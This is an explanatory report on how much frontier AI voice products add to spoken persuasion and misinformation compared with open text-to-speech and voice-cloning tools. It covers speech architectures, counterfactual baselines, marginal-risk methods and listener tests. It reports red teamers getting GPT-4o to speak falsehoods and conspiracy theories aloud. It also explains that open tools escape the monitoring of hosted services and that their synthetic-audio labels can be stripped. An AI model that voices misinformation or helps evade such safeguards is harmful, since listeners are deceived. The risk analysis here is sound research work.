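# How much frontier AI speech adds to spoken persuasion and misinformation when open text-to-speech tools already exist

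## Speech models, text-to-speech and the question of uplift

Speech generation software produces audio that sounds like a person talking. Its simplest form is text-to-speech (TTS), which turns a written script into spoken audio. Other systems copy a particular person's voice from a short recording, or hold a spoken conversation and compose their own replies. Large AI developers now offer such conversation in their main products, and speech models that anyone can download for free can do some of the same things. Someone could use either kind of tool to change minds or spread a falsehood. The uplift from the developers' models is how much more that person could achieve with them than with the best alternative available. It depends partly on how the systems are engineered, because they give their operators control over different things.

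### How software produces speech

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a classification of the harms of speech generators, divides a basic TTS system into two parts. A text-analysis module converts the script into a linguistic representation of its pronunciation, intonation, rhythm and emphasis. A synthesis algorithm then converts that representation into a sound wave. Most current systems use neural networks for this. An acoustic model predicts the acoustic features of the speech from letters or phonemes (the separate sounds of a language), and a vocoder turns those features into audio. Some recent designs merge these two steps.

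The operator of a text-to-speech (TTS) system chooses every word, because the input is a script. The voice is usually a stock one. The tone follows from the text, although some newer systems also accept written instructions about style, such as to read a sentence in the voice of an old man. The output is a recorded clip, so its pace and pauses cannot adapt to a listener, and it cannot answer objections.

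Voice cloning adds a second input, a sample of somebody's speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how one such model works. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, and it learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text, across different voices, accents and speaking styles. To imitate a new speaker, it needs the text and 15 seconds of that person's speech. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the audio closely matches how the speaker would have said the words. The model needs no retraining for each new speaker, so a few sentences from a public interview could in principle be a sufficient sample.

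Voice conversion differs from cloning in that its main input is a spoken performance. One person says the lines, and the software makes the recording sound like somebody else. If the software changes only the speaker's identity, it can preserve the performer's delivery, so a human actor can provide emotion that the script doesn't specify.

None of these tools holds a conversation by itself. A cascaded pipeline does so by running three models in series. Speech recognition transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply, and TTS reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). The transcript drops tone and pacing, so a sarcastic "fine" and a sincere one reach the language model as the same text. The pipeline is also slow. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive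 voice AI* (2026) that earlier systems relied on a small model, the turn detector, to estimate when the user had finished. The language model cannot start until the detector fires, so firing late delays the reply, while firing too early cuts the user off. However, a builder can choose each part separately, pairing any text model with any TTS voice, including a cloned one.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate TTS step. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for an early speech-to-speech model, describes a single neural network that processes text, images and sound. GPT-4o responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average, close to human response time in conversation. Because the same network generates the words and the sound, an instruction can change the tone mid-conversation. The model can technically change the speaker's voice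 too. In testing, OpenAI observed rare instances in which GPT-4o unintentionally produced speech that resembled the user's own voice. OpenAI used training and controls in the service to restrict the released model to preset voices. GPT-4o's voice mode still took turns, and a brief pause or background noise could trigger a reply at the wrong moment.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, has no separate turn detector. It is full-duplex, meaning it can process incoming audio while generating its own. It decides many times per second whether to speak, pause, interrupt or keep listening, and it can say "mhmm" while the user talks. For questions that need a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the task to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and speaks the result. This matters for uplift because, when the voice model is delivering an argument that the text model supplied, anyone with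 access to the text model can already get that argument.

| System | Words | Speaker identity | Tone | Timing and interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | Operator's script, word for word | Stock voice | Follows from the text; sometimes a written style direction | Pace within the clip only; no interruption |
| Voice cloning | Operator's script, word for word | Any speaker for whom the operator has a sample | Shaped by the sample and the text | Pace within the clip only; no interruption |
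| Cascaded pipeline | Language model, under the operator's instructions | Whatever voice the TTS part offers | Set by the TTS part; the user's own tone is lost | Waits for the end of a turn; the builder must handle interruptions |
| Speech-to-speech, turn-based | The model, under the operator's instructions | Preset voices in GPT-4o | Generated with the words; responds to instructions | Fast replies, but still in turns; the user can break in |
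| Speech-to-speech, full-duplex | The model, with help from a text model | Predefined voices in ChatGPT | Generated with the words; responds to instructions | Continuous; either side can break in |

Plain TTS gives an operator more control over words than a conversational model does, but less control over timing. It is the most reliable way to have an exact sentence spoken. A conversational model composes its own sentences and may decline to say what the operator wants, but it can answer a listener.

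### Frontier products and open tools

"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier voice product is a spoken interface to one of them. The model that speaks need not be the strongest one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1 as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several evaluations of intelligence. GPT-Live-1 still counts as a frontier product because of the models it delegates to.

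A speech tool is open when anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it without the developer's supervision. People reach a hosted service through the developer's app or programming interface (API), where the developer can limit the voices, block an output or close an account. An open stack is a cascaded pipeline or speech-to-speech system built wholly from downloadable models, so no developer can block what its operator sends to listeners. A frontier model could in principle be open, but the voice products below are hosted services.

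GPT-Live is the best documented of them. OpenAI said more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that figure includes dictation, which doesn't require the software to speak. In September the company opened the model to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), they can set its tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions, choose the text model that does the reasoning, including one from another company, and connect it to the telephone network. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, Quip, reached ChatGPT on 15 October. McNeal's *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026) reported that OpenAI plans to retire its two older voice modes on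 11 December, but will keep Advanced Voice for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them.

GPT-Live-1, paired with the text model GPT-6 Astra, trails two competitors and leads a third on the voice index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, from November 2026, gives scores of 87.1 for Phonic 1, 86.9 for Grok Voice 3.0, 83.2 for the GPT-Live-1 pairing and 77.3 for Eleven Realtime Max. That comparison does not include Google's Gemini Live. A high score on a test of voice agents should not be taken as evidence of persuasive power. OpenAI's evaluations, published with the API release, cover such things as customer-service tasks, turn-taking and software tool use, and none measures whether a listener's opinion changed.

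### Three uses, and two kinds of effect

Worries about persuasive synthetic speech conflate several uses that require different technology. One is a recorded clip that spreads a falsehood without imitating a real person's voice, such as an invented news bulletin or testimony from a nonexistent witness. Plain TTS is enough to make one, and the clip's success depends on whether listeners believe the claim.

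A recorded clip that imitates a real person relies on that person's authority, and making one requires voice cloning, voice conversion or a good human mimic. The clip deceives listeners about who is speaking, even though the words themselves might be true. Hutiri and colleagues observe that impersonation is rarely the only harm in such incidents, and that people often use it for another purpose, such as trolling, swaying an election or polarising a society.

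The remaining use is arguing for a position in a live conversation. This requires a cascaded pipeline or a speech-to-speech model, because the software must process spoken objections and respond to them. The voice can be openly artificial, and every claim can be accurate.

Real cases do not always fit these categories. Hutiri and colleagues describe attacks in the United States in which anonymous perpetrators used synthetic voices to phone the police with false bomb threats, which led officers to close schools and hospitals. The calls spread a falsehood, but they did not require any particular person's voice and reached their target by telephone instead of through a published clip. A scammer who speaks live in a cloned voice combines imitation with conversation. The distinction is still useful because a tool may add a lot to one use and nothing to another.

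Persuasion and misinformation are also different. Persuasion is a change in opinion or behaviour that a message causes, while misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its effect. A caller who wins a voter over with accurate figures about a tax has persuaded without misinforming. A listener may also believe an invented story about a politician she already dislikes and vote as she would have anyway, in which case a survey of party preference would show no change.

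The distinction between misinformation and persuasion affects both measurement and rules. Researchers studying misinformation have to test whether people accept a particular false claim, while those studying persuasion compare the opinions or behavior of people who received a message with those of a control group. OpenAI forbids users to intentionally deceive or mislead others, but a campaigner who argues only from true premises may never break that rule, however many people the campaign persuades.

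### The red teamers' concern

The question of what speech adds came up early, during the testing of GPT-4o. Developers often ask red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to look for failures before a release. OpenAI worked with more than 100 red teamers from outside the company, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They listed persuasion, misinformation and political science among their fields. The testing ran in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first, ten people tried single exchanges with an unfinished version, and in the last, 65 people held real-time conversations through the iPhone app.

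These red teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew that its text models would do this. The red teamers' new concern was that such material "may be more persuasive or harmful when delivered through audio", especially if a user told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

The concern is reasonable, and the people who raised it had relevant expertise, but it does not establish uplift. Red teaming shows what an operator can get out of a model, while the concern is about how listeners respond. Testing that requires playing them the audio and comparing them with people who heard something else. OpenAI ran a separate persuasion study and then rated GPT-4o's voice a low risk, but the study measured hypothetical party preference, so it did not test whether people believe a falsehood more readily when they hear it.

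The red teamers' comparison of audio with text also does not establish uplift from GPT-4o. Even if a spoken falsehood does persuade more people than a written one, that would be equally true of speech from a free TTS program or a person with a microphone. GPT-4o provides uplift only if its speech outperforms the other speech an actor could obtain. The behaviour that prompted the concern was repeating a given sentence aloud, which TTS programs already do without the user having to persuade a model to comply.

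OpenAI's description of a related risk supports the same conclusion. The company said the dangers of impersonation and of spreading false information through generated voices were very similar to those it had identified with Voice Engine, its earlier cloning model. This is limited evidence, because only a small group of partners could use Voice Engine's custom voices at the time, and a capability familiar to a developer can still be unavailable to most people. Reported incidents are stronger evidence. Hutiri and colleagues found 35 reported cases between 2019 and 2023, all before GPT-4o, in which harm was traceable to speech generation. These cases show that people could already do damage with older tools, but not how much more they could have done with a better one.

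The remaining concern is emotional delivery. A model that can adjust its tone on request, and sound indignant or tender in reply to what a listener has just said, can do something a fixed recording cannot. Most of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's speech could not have detected whether this affects listeners, because they scored only the text of what the model said. Emotive delivery might make a falsehood more convincing, or it might put listeners on their guard. Even if it were clearly more persuasive than a flat synthetic voice, that would count as uplift only for someone who had no better alternative to the model than a flat voice.

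## How a counterfactual baseline is defined

Any uplift figure depends on its counterfactual baseline, which is the best alternative the actor would have without the frontier model. Changing only the baseline can make a large uplift small or a positive one negative.

### The uplift formula

Uplift = E[R with the frontier model] − E[R with the best alternative]

R is the result the actor wants, such as the average shift in listeners' opinions or the share of listeners who come to believe a false claim. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an attempt could turn out. The actor, the audience and the budget must be the same in both terms. If the actor has several alternatives, the second term uses the one with the highest expected result.

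The formula can give a negative number. In that case, an informed actor would keep using the alternative, so the frontier model would add nothing rather than protect anyone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word "uplift" implies that improvement is the expected outcome, and so biases how researchers design and report studies. It recommends replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual. If any of these changes, the trial measures something different. For speech, a suitable description would be "a randomised trial estimating the effect of GPT-Live's speech on belief in a false claim among British adults, compared with an open text-to-speech voice reading the same script".

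### From uplift to marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm a tool adds to the harm that would occur without it. The effect on each listener is only part of that. In a simple model of spoken misinformation, five factors multiply together:

Expected harm = attempts × listeners per attempt × share of them the message reaches despite defences × effect per listener × harm per unit of effect

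Marginal risk is this product with the tool minus the same product without it. A tool that is no more convincing than its predecessors can still raise the risk if people who would otherwise have done nothing use it to make attempts. A more convincing voice adds no harm if a platform always removes the clip before anyone plays it. The model is crude because the factors affect one another. For example, a campaign that makes ten times as many calls will probably attract more attention from the telephone company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly separates uplift in hacking into estimates for efficacy, volume and targets.

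### Six steps for assessing spoken misinformation

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. They wrote it for open foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models whose weights are widely available. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this did not make those studies wrong, but meant they were insufficient to show an increase in risk.

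Their procedure begins by identifying the threat: who the actor is, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse. The description should be as specific as "a campaign with two employees telephones 10,000 voters and tells them that their polling station has moved", rather than just "spoken misinformation". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of actor: ordinary users who take tools as they find them, skilled developers who can adapt a model on a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. In practice, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

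The second step is to estimate the risk that exists without the new model. People already spread falsehoods by telephone, radio and voice message, in their own voices and in synthetic ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to quantify such a baseline by estimating every parameter of the scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and having a specialist review the result. For speech, incident reports are weak evidence because lists of incidents, such as the 35 cases that Hutiri and colleagues collected, omit the clips that failed and seldom record how many listeners believed the ones that spread.

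Existing defences come third. Kapoor and colleagues include both technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws. A telephone company could block the numbers behind the polling-station calls, and the election office could publish a correction. Both measures would work equally well whether the voice came from a frontier model, a free program or a volunteer. A more realistic voice helps only against defences that depend on noticing that the voice is synthetic, such as a listener hanging up on anything that sounds like a robot. An assessment therefore has to separate defences that depend on the sound of the voice from those that act on distribution.

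Once the assessor has established the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, the fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. This is the step that assessments most often omit. One of the seven studies showed that language models make disinformation cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the study did not establish whether the disinformation changed anyone's mind, and that it left out the cost of distribution, which probably exceeds the cost of creation. Another study, on voice-cloning scams, described the threat clearly but made hardly any direct comparison with other technology that could serve the same purpose. In 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

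The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever risk is new. Defences adapt, and the same technology can improve them, as when developers use language models to build better disinformation detectors. If a new voice could fool listeners but software could still identify it, a telephone network that ran the software would remove most of the added risk. Defence would also be easier if the developer could withdraw the voice or mark its output.

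Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. For spoken misinformation, these include whether the actor knows about the free tools, how quickly those tools will improve, and whether an effect measured in a survey would also occur in ordinary life. Two researchers who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about the marginal risk of a voice model only because they differ on one of these assumptions.

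### When the new tool is closed and the baseline is open

Kapoor and colleagues asked what an open model adds when closed models and web search already exist. For frontier speech the comparison is reversed, because the new tool is a hosted service and the main alternatives are programs that anyone can download. Their method allows for this, since they say the baseline need not be the status quo and can even be hypothetical. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer. However, three parts of the analysis change.

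Some defences now apply only to the new tool. OpenAI checks what the user says and what GPT-Live generates during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. An open speech tool on the operator's own computer has no such supervision, and the operator can remove any label that identifies its audio as synthetic. The first term of the uplift formula should therefore measure what an actor can achieve with the service's restrictions in place, and the second what the actor can achieve with an unrestricted tool. The actor may get a worse result from the service even if its voice is more capable.

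These restrictions do not always work. In their analysis of software that finds security flaws, Kapoor and colleagues noted that an attacker and a defender can make the same request, so even a developer who monitors every request may not recognise misuse. The problem is worse for persuasion. A debating student and a covert influence campaign could both ask for a warm argument for a lower fuel tax, in identical words.

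Hosted voices also differ from open tools in that a developer can withdraw them, which returns the actor to the baseline. The baseline cannot fall below what open tools offer now, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

The third change is in how the open tool is measured. Tse and colleagues argue that a fair assessment of an open model covers what a capable operator could get out of it after further training, not only the model as released. Their aim is to keep developers from underestimating the danger of their own open models, but when an open model is the baseline for frontier speech, the same approach lowers the estimate of how much danger frontier speech adds. Comparing a polished commercial voice with an open voice at its default settings makes the baseline too low and the estimated uplift too high, at least for an actor with the skill to adjust the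 open voice.

### Six candidate baselines

There are at least six things with which an evaluator could compare frontier speech.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Actor for whom it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Does frontier speech change minds at all? | A lone prankster who would otherwise not bother |
| The same words as text | Does hearing the words add anything to reading them? | A campaign or state that can post or send written messages |
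| A human speaker | Can frontier speech match a person? | A campaign with volunteers, a state with paid staff, or a prankster making a single call |
| An open voice reading the frontier model's words | Does the frontier voice add anything once the actor has the frontier text? | A campaign or state with access to a text model, or a prankster with some technical skill |
| A complete open stack | What does the whole frontier product add, words included? | A state or campaign that avoids hosted services, or cannot use them |
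| The previous frontier model | What does the latest release add? | Any existing customer, as long as the older model remains available |

Comparing a message with no message measures its persuasive effect. This is useful, but it is seldom the uplift from a particular product, because few organised actors would stay silent if that product did not exist. The exception is the impulsive prankster who would not have recorded a fake news bulletin if the feature were not already on their phone.

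Text is a good baseline for isolating the effect of hearing a message, because the words stay the same, but it represents an actor's choices less well. Text may be useless for reaching drivers or people who read with difficulty, and someone who can send text can usually generate speech too.

The human baseline depends heavily on who is speaking, and a bored volunteer reading from a sheet would give very different results from a trained canvasser. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) argues that comparisons between people and AI models are often not rigorous or open enough to be meaningful. For speech, an evaluator would need to report at least how they chose the speakers, how the speakers were trained and paid, and whether they could depart from the script. Actors also differ in the speakers they can use, since a state can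 hire many skilled ones, a campaign may have a few, and a prankster has only their own voice.

The best baseline for measuring what frontier *speech* adds is an open text-to-speech voice reading the frontier model's words, which in a recorded clip changes the audio and keeps the argument the same. The comparison is less clean in a live conversation, because sending the model's text through a separate voice also adds delay and may lose the listener's tone, so the measured difference includes timing as well as sound.

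The open stack removes the frontier model entirely, so the difference reflects the combined effect of the model's words, voice and conversational timing. This is the right baseline for asking what would happen if a developer had never released the model in any form. It is also realistic for a state agency that doesn't want a foreign company to hold records of its conversations.

The previous frontier model is a convenient baseline for a developer deciding whether a release needs new safeguards. But this baseline changes with every release, and the actor may not be able to use the older model. For example, once OpenAI retires its older voice modes in December, a customer who loses access to GPT-Live cannot go back to them.

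Developers' safety policies define the baseline differently. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares their wording as of October 2025. Microsoft's policy compares a model with available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's names existing tools such as internet search. Meta's threshold applies only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. None of these clauses concerns everyday misinformation, but their wording would matter if they were applied to it. Under Meta's test, no voice model could ever count as a cause of spoken falsehoods, because people already spread them. Even a policy with a clear baseline may lack a clear threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for making "material uplift" its limit without saying how much uplift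 is material.

### An invented example

Suppose an experiment measured opinion on a 100-point scale and produced the following average shifts, compared with no message. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Shift in opinion (invented) | Uplift of frontier speech over it |
|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | 10 points | −3.5 |
| Frontier speech | 6.5 points | n/a |
| Open voice, same words | 6 points | +0.5 |
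| Complete open stack | 4.5 points | +2 |

One experiment has produced three different uplifts, each correct for a different baseline. For a campaign with plenty of good volunteers, the best alternative is a person, and the frontier model does 3.5 points worse. A campaign that has no volunteers but can use the frontier text model gains 0.5 points from the frontier voice. If the frontier model did not exist in any form, that campaign would have to use the open stack, so the whole product adds 2 points. Of those 2 points, 1.5 come from the frontier model's words and 0.5 from its voice, so reporting all 2 as the uplift from speech would overstate it by a factor of four.

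The best alternative also depends on reach. If the volunteers can speak to 200 people in a week and either automated system can call 10,000, the volunteers produce 200 × 10 = 2,000 points of opinion change in total, frontier speech produces 65,000 and the open voice produces 60,000. Although the human speaker was the best alternative per listener, the volunteers' weekly total is by far the smallest. For an actor who cares about the total, the best alternative is therefore the open voice, and the frontier voice's uplift over it is 5,000 points, or about 8%.

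Existing defences can make even that uplift negative. If the hosted service detected and stopped one call in ten before it had any effect, while nothing stopped the open voice, frontier speech would reach 9,000 people and produce 58,500 points, an uplift of −1,500. A real evaluation would also have to account for chance, because detecting an effect of half a point takes far more participants than detecting one of six points.

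### "Available" is not the same as "used"

The formula assumes that the actor would find and use the best alternative. Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt this when they examine a related claim, that a developer can safely relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They say the claim holds for misuse only if bad actors know about the other model, can switch to it with little effort, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

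A prankster may have ChatGPT on their phone and never have heard of an open text-to-speech tool. Even one who has may need to install software and find a computer that can run a downloaded model. If the prankster would not have used the best available alternative, an evaluator who uses it as the baseline will underestimate the uplift.

One way to correct this is to weight each alternative by the chance that the actor would use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prankster has a 50% chance of getting the open stack to work and would otherwise give up. The expected result without the frontier model is half of 4.5 points, or 2.25, so the uplift of frontier speech is 4.25 points instead of 2. For a state with a technical staff, the chance is close to 100%, so the weighting changes almost nothing. Convenience is therefore a real source of uplift, but mainly for the least capable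 actors. This uplift can also be short-lived because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a skilled team can modify an open model and redistribute it, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

Combining tools also complicates the accounting. A frontier text model can write a speech, and an open cloning tool can then read it in a politician's voice, which the hosted voice service would not provide. The combination may do more harm than either tool alone. However, the frontier model contributes only text, so the harm should be counted when assessing the text model and is not evidence of uplift from frontier speech.

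### Whether comparison excuses a high risk

A more fundamental objection is that comparing a product with existing tools lets developers justify almost anything once the existing risk is high enough. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. The post also argues that a developer can keep the risk added by each release small by releasing more often, and that ten companies which each raise the risk by 1% in a month raise it by about 10% together.

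Other writers reach similar conclusions in more measured terms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can look safe compared with the last while the cumulative danger becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues add that comparison with competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard for the rest. As an analogy, they doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had more passenger deaths.

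Kapoor and colleagues say that a marginal risk can be large, because "marginal" refers to a comparison. People had used Photoshop for years to make fake sexual images of others, yet Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk, because the models made it much easier for people without skill to produce images of a specific person. They also say that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release, since it does not weigh benefits against risks.

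That reply deals with the misreading but not with the accumulation of small steps. Expressing the increase in absolute terms partly addresses the second problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by comparing a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, which would be far less serious. By the same logic, a given percentage increase in the number of people misled by spoken falsehoods is more serious when the existing problem is larger. If spoken falsehoods already misled a million people a year (an invented figure), a voice model that added 1% would mislead 10,000 more.

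The comparison with the careless laboratory is also weaker for speech than it first appears. A second laboratory adds a separate chance of a pandemic. A propagandist who switches from an open voice to a frontier one replaces the old tool and keeps the same audience, so the switch adds only the difference between the two tools. The analogy holds when the frontier voice brings in people who would not otherwise have acted, or lets existing actors reach listeners they could not have reached before. An assessment of marginal risk should already count these extra attempts and extra reach, but measuring only the effect per listener would leave them out.

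Uplift over existing tools is the right measure of what frontier speech contributes, but it does not show whether the total amount of spoken deception is tolerable. A developer that reports an uplift of half a point should therefore also report the expected harm with and without the model, so readers can see how high the baseline already is.

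## What open speech tools already provide

In late 2026, anyone with a laptop can use open tools to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and make it read any script. These tools therefore set a high baseline for judging what frontier speech adds to recorded clips. Developers' own measurements give some idea of how good open voices are, but tests on listeners are more informative.

### The leading open models

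Open TTS models now offer many of the features of commercial services. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team that clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Users can also describe a new voice in writing, or tell the model how to deliver a line. Voxtral TTS, from the French company Mistral, also needs a three-second sample. Mistral says the model's speech is emotionally expressive, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices*.

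Voice cloning no longer requires much hardware. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone and lets users set the speaking rate. It has 886 million parameters, or weights, but uses only about 100 million at each step. The model's download page, Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, lists 43 languages and recommends a reference clip of five to ten seconds. *X-Voice* (2026) presents a smaller model that can make a cloned voice speak languages the original speaker may not know.

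Fish Audio S2 Pro was the highest-ranked open model in a large blind vote in June 2026. It covers more than 80 languages, according to the third-party Spokes Wiki page *Fish Audio S2 Pro*, but its research licence requires businesses to pay for commercial use. That requirement matters to a legitimate campaign consultant but will not stop a fraudster who has already downloaded the weights.

| Open model | Cloning | Languages | Parameters | Licence |
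|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3-second sample | 10 | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Voxtral TTS | 3-second sample | 9 | 4 billion | Open weights |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 5–10 second sample | 43 | 0.9 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| X-Voice | Sample, no transcript needed | 30 | 0.4 billion | Openly released |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Sample with its transcript | More than 80 | 4.4 billion | Research use; commercial use costs extra |

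Google's hosted Gemini 3.8 TTS needs 30 seconds of audio and a consent check before it will clone a voice, Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. The minimum sample length does not show how good the clone is, but it determines whose voice an operator can copy. A tool that needs only three seconds can work from a clip about as long as a voicemail greeting.

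These models also start speaking quickly. The Qwen team reports 97 milliseconds to the first piece of audio, and Mistral reports 70 milliseconds for a typical request to Voxtral. Each company tested its own system under its own conditions, so the figures do not show that Voxtral is faster. They also are not comparable with GPT-4o's 320 milliseconds, which covered both hearing a person and answering.

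There are also open speech-to-speech models. The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a full-duplex model, in 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in 2025. An open system can therefore use either one of these models or a pipeline built around a voice in the table.

### What the developers' scores show

Clark and colleagues tested about a dozen systems on 55 sets of recordings, 35 of clean read speech and 20 of speech recorded in everyday conditions. One program transcribed each generated clip to measure the word error rate, which is the share of words that did not match the script. Another program compared the clone with a sample of the speaker and gave a similarity score of up to 100.

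ZONOS3-Mini had an average word error rate of 6.7% and a similarity score of 81.2. OmniVoice, another small model, scored 6.6% and 83.1. Real recordings had an error rate of 9.5% and a similarity score of only 73.8, so the software rated the clones as closer to the sample than a second recording of the actual speaker. Since a clone cannot resemble a person more than that person does, the clones probably scored higher because they vary less than a human speaker, or because they copy the sound of the original recording along with the voice. Once a model has passed the human score, a further gain is weak evidence that its clones would fool anyone.

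Another reason for caution about ZONOS3-Mini's figures is that, in the last stage of training, its developers rewarded the model for doing well with the same kinds of scoring software that they used in the evaluation. They also compared it with closed systems in German, English, Spanish and Chinese, and report that it had the second-highest similarity score on clean recordings and the highest on everyday ones, with word error rates close to those of the closed systems. This is useful evidence that open cloning is competitive, but the developers produced it themselves and used no listeners.

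### Blind listening tests

The largest regular comparison of text-to-speech models by human listeners is Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena. Listeners hear two clips of the same text without knowing which models made them, and choose the one that sounds more natural, with no option to declare a tie. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most votes come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

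Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* gave these scores in June 2026:

| Rank in group | Leading models overall, all hosted | Leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fun-Realtime-TTS: 1,224 | Fish Audio S2 Pro: 1,117 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS: 1,222 | Step Audio EditX: 1,115 |
| 3 | Realtime TTS-2: 1,212 | Voxtral TTS: 1,081 |
| 4 | Sonic 3.5: 1,203 | Kokoro 82M: 1,066 |
| 5 | xAI Text to Speech: 1,200 | Magpie-Multilingual 357M: 1,065 |

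The scores use the Elo scale, which chess players know as a rating system. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning, and it converts into an expected share of votes:

Expected share for the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The open model Fish Audio S2 Pro trailed the hosted Fun-Realtime-TTS by 107 points, so the formula predicts that listeners would prefer the open model about 35% of the time. They would prefer even Kokoro, which has only 82 million parameters, to Fun-Realtime-TTS about 29% of the time. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the best hosted model scored 1,208 and Fish Audio S2 Pro scored 1,121, which corresponds to a 38% share for the open model.

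The ranking changes often, and small differences in it mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), published on 3 June, gave that model a margin of error of ±16 points when only 24 points separated the top five. By August, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus led with 1,236, followed by Speechify's Simba 3.2 with 1,234, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1,214, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*. Some of the best hosted voices thus come from companies that specialise in speech. For an actor willing to pay for a hosted service, one of these may be the best alternative to a frontier developer's voice, and the uplift from the frontier voice could be close to zero.

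Hosted models do outscore open ones in Artificial Analysis's listener votes, but the gap is easy to misread. Listeners cannot vote for a tie, so a small difference that most of them notice produces a large gap in scores. They also compare two synthetic clips, never a synthetic clip with a recording of a person. If both clips sounded fully human, listeners would still have to pick one, perhaps because they liked the speaker. Part of the gap may come from the choice of voices, since hosted services use their own stock voices, while open models without stock voices clone professional actors. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate contest in which every model clones the same reference voices, which is a fairer test of the models.

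Listeners may also prefer a clone that sounds less like the original speaker. In tests that the video company HeyGen describes in *HeyGen Voice* (2026), listeners preferred one of its clones as a narrator over a clone from Cartesia, a rival company, in 78% of decided votes. When asked which clip sounded more like the original speaker, they chose HeyGen's in only 23%. HeyGen had given its clone a cleaner, studio-like delivery at the expense of likeness. An impersonator who chose a tool by its preference score could therefore get a less convincing voice.

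Developers' own listening tests can also become outdated quickly. Mistral reported that people found Voxtral more natural than Flash v2.5, a hosted model from ElevenLabs, the company behind many of the cloned voices in academic studies. But ElevenLabs had already released a newer model, and by October 2026 HeyGen was comparing its own system with ElevenLabs v4.

### Can people tell a clone from a person?

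Impersonation depends on whether listeners notice that the voice is cloned, and several studies have tested this. The two most detailed used ElevenLabs, a commercial hosted tool, so they are only indirect evidence about open tools.

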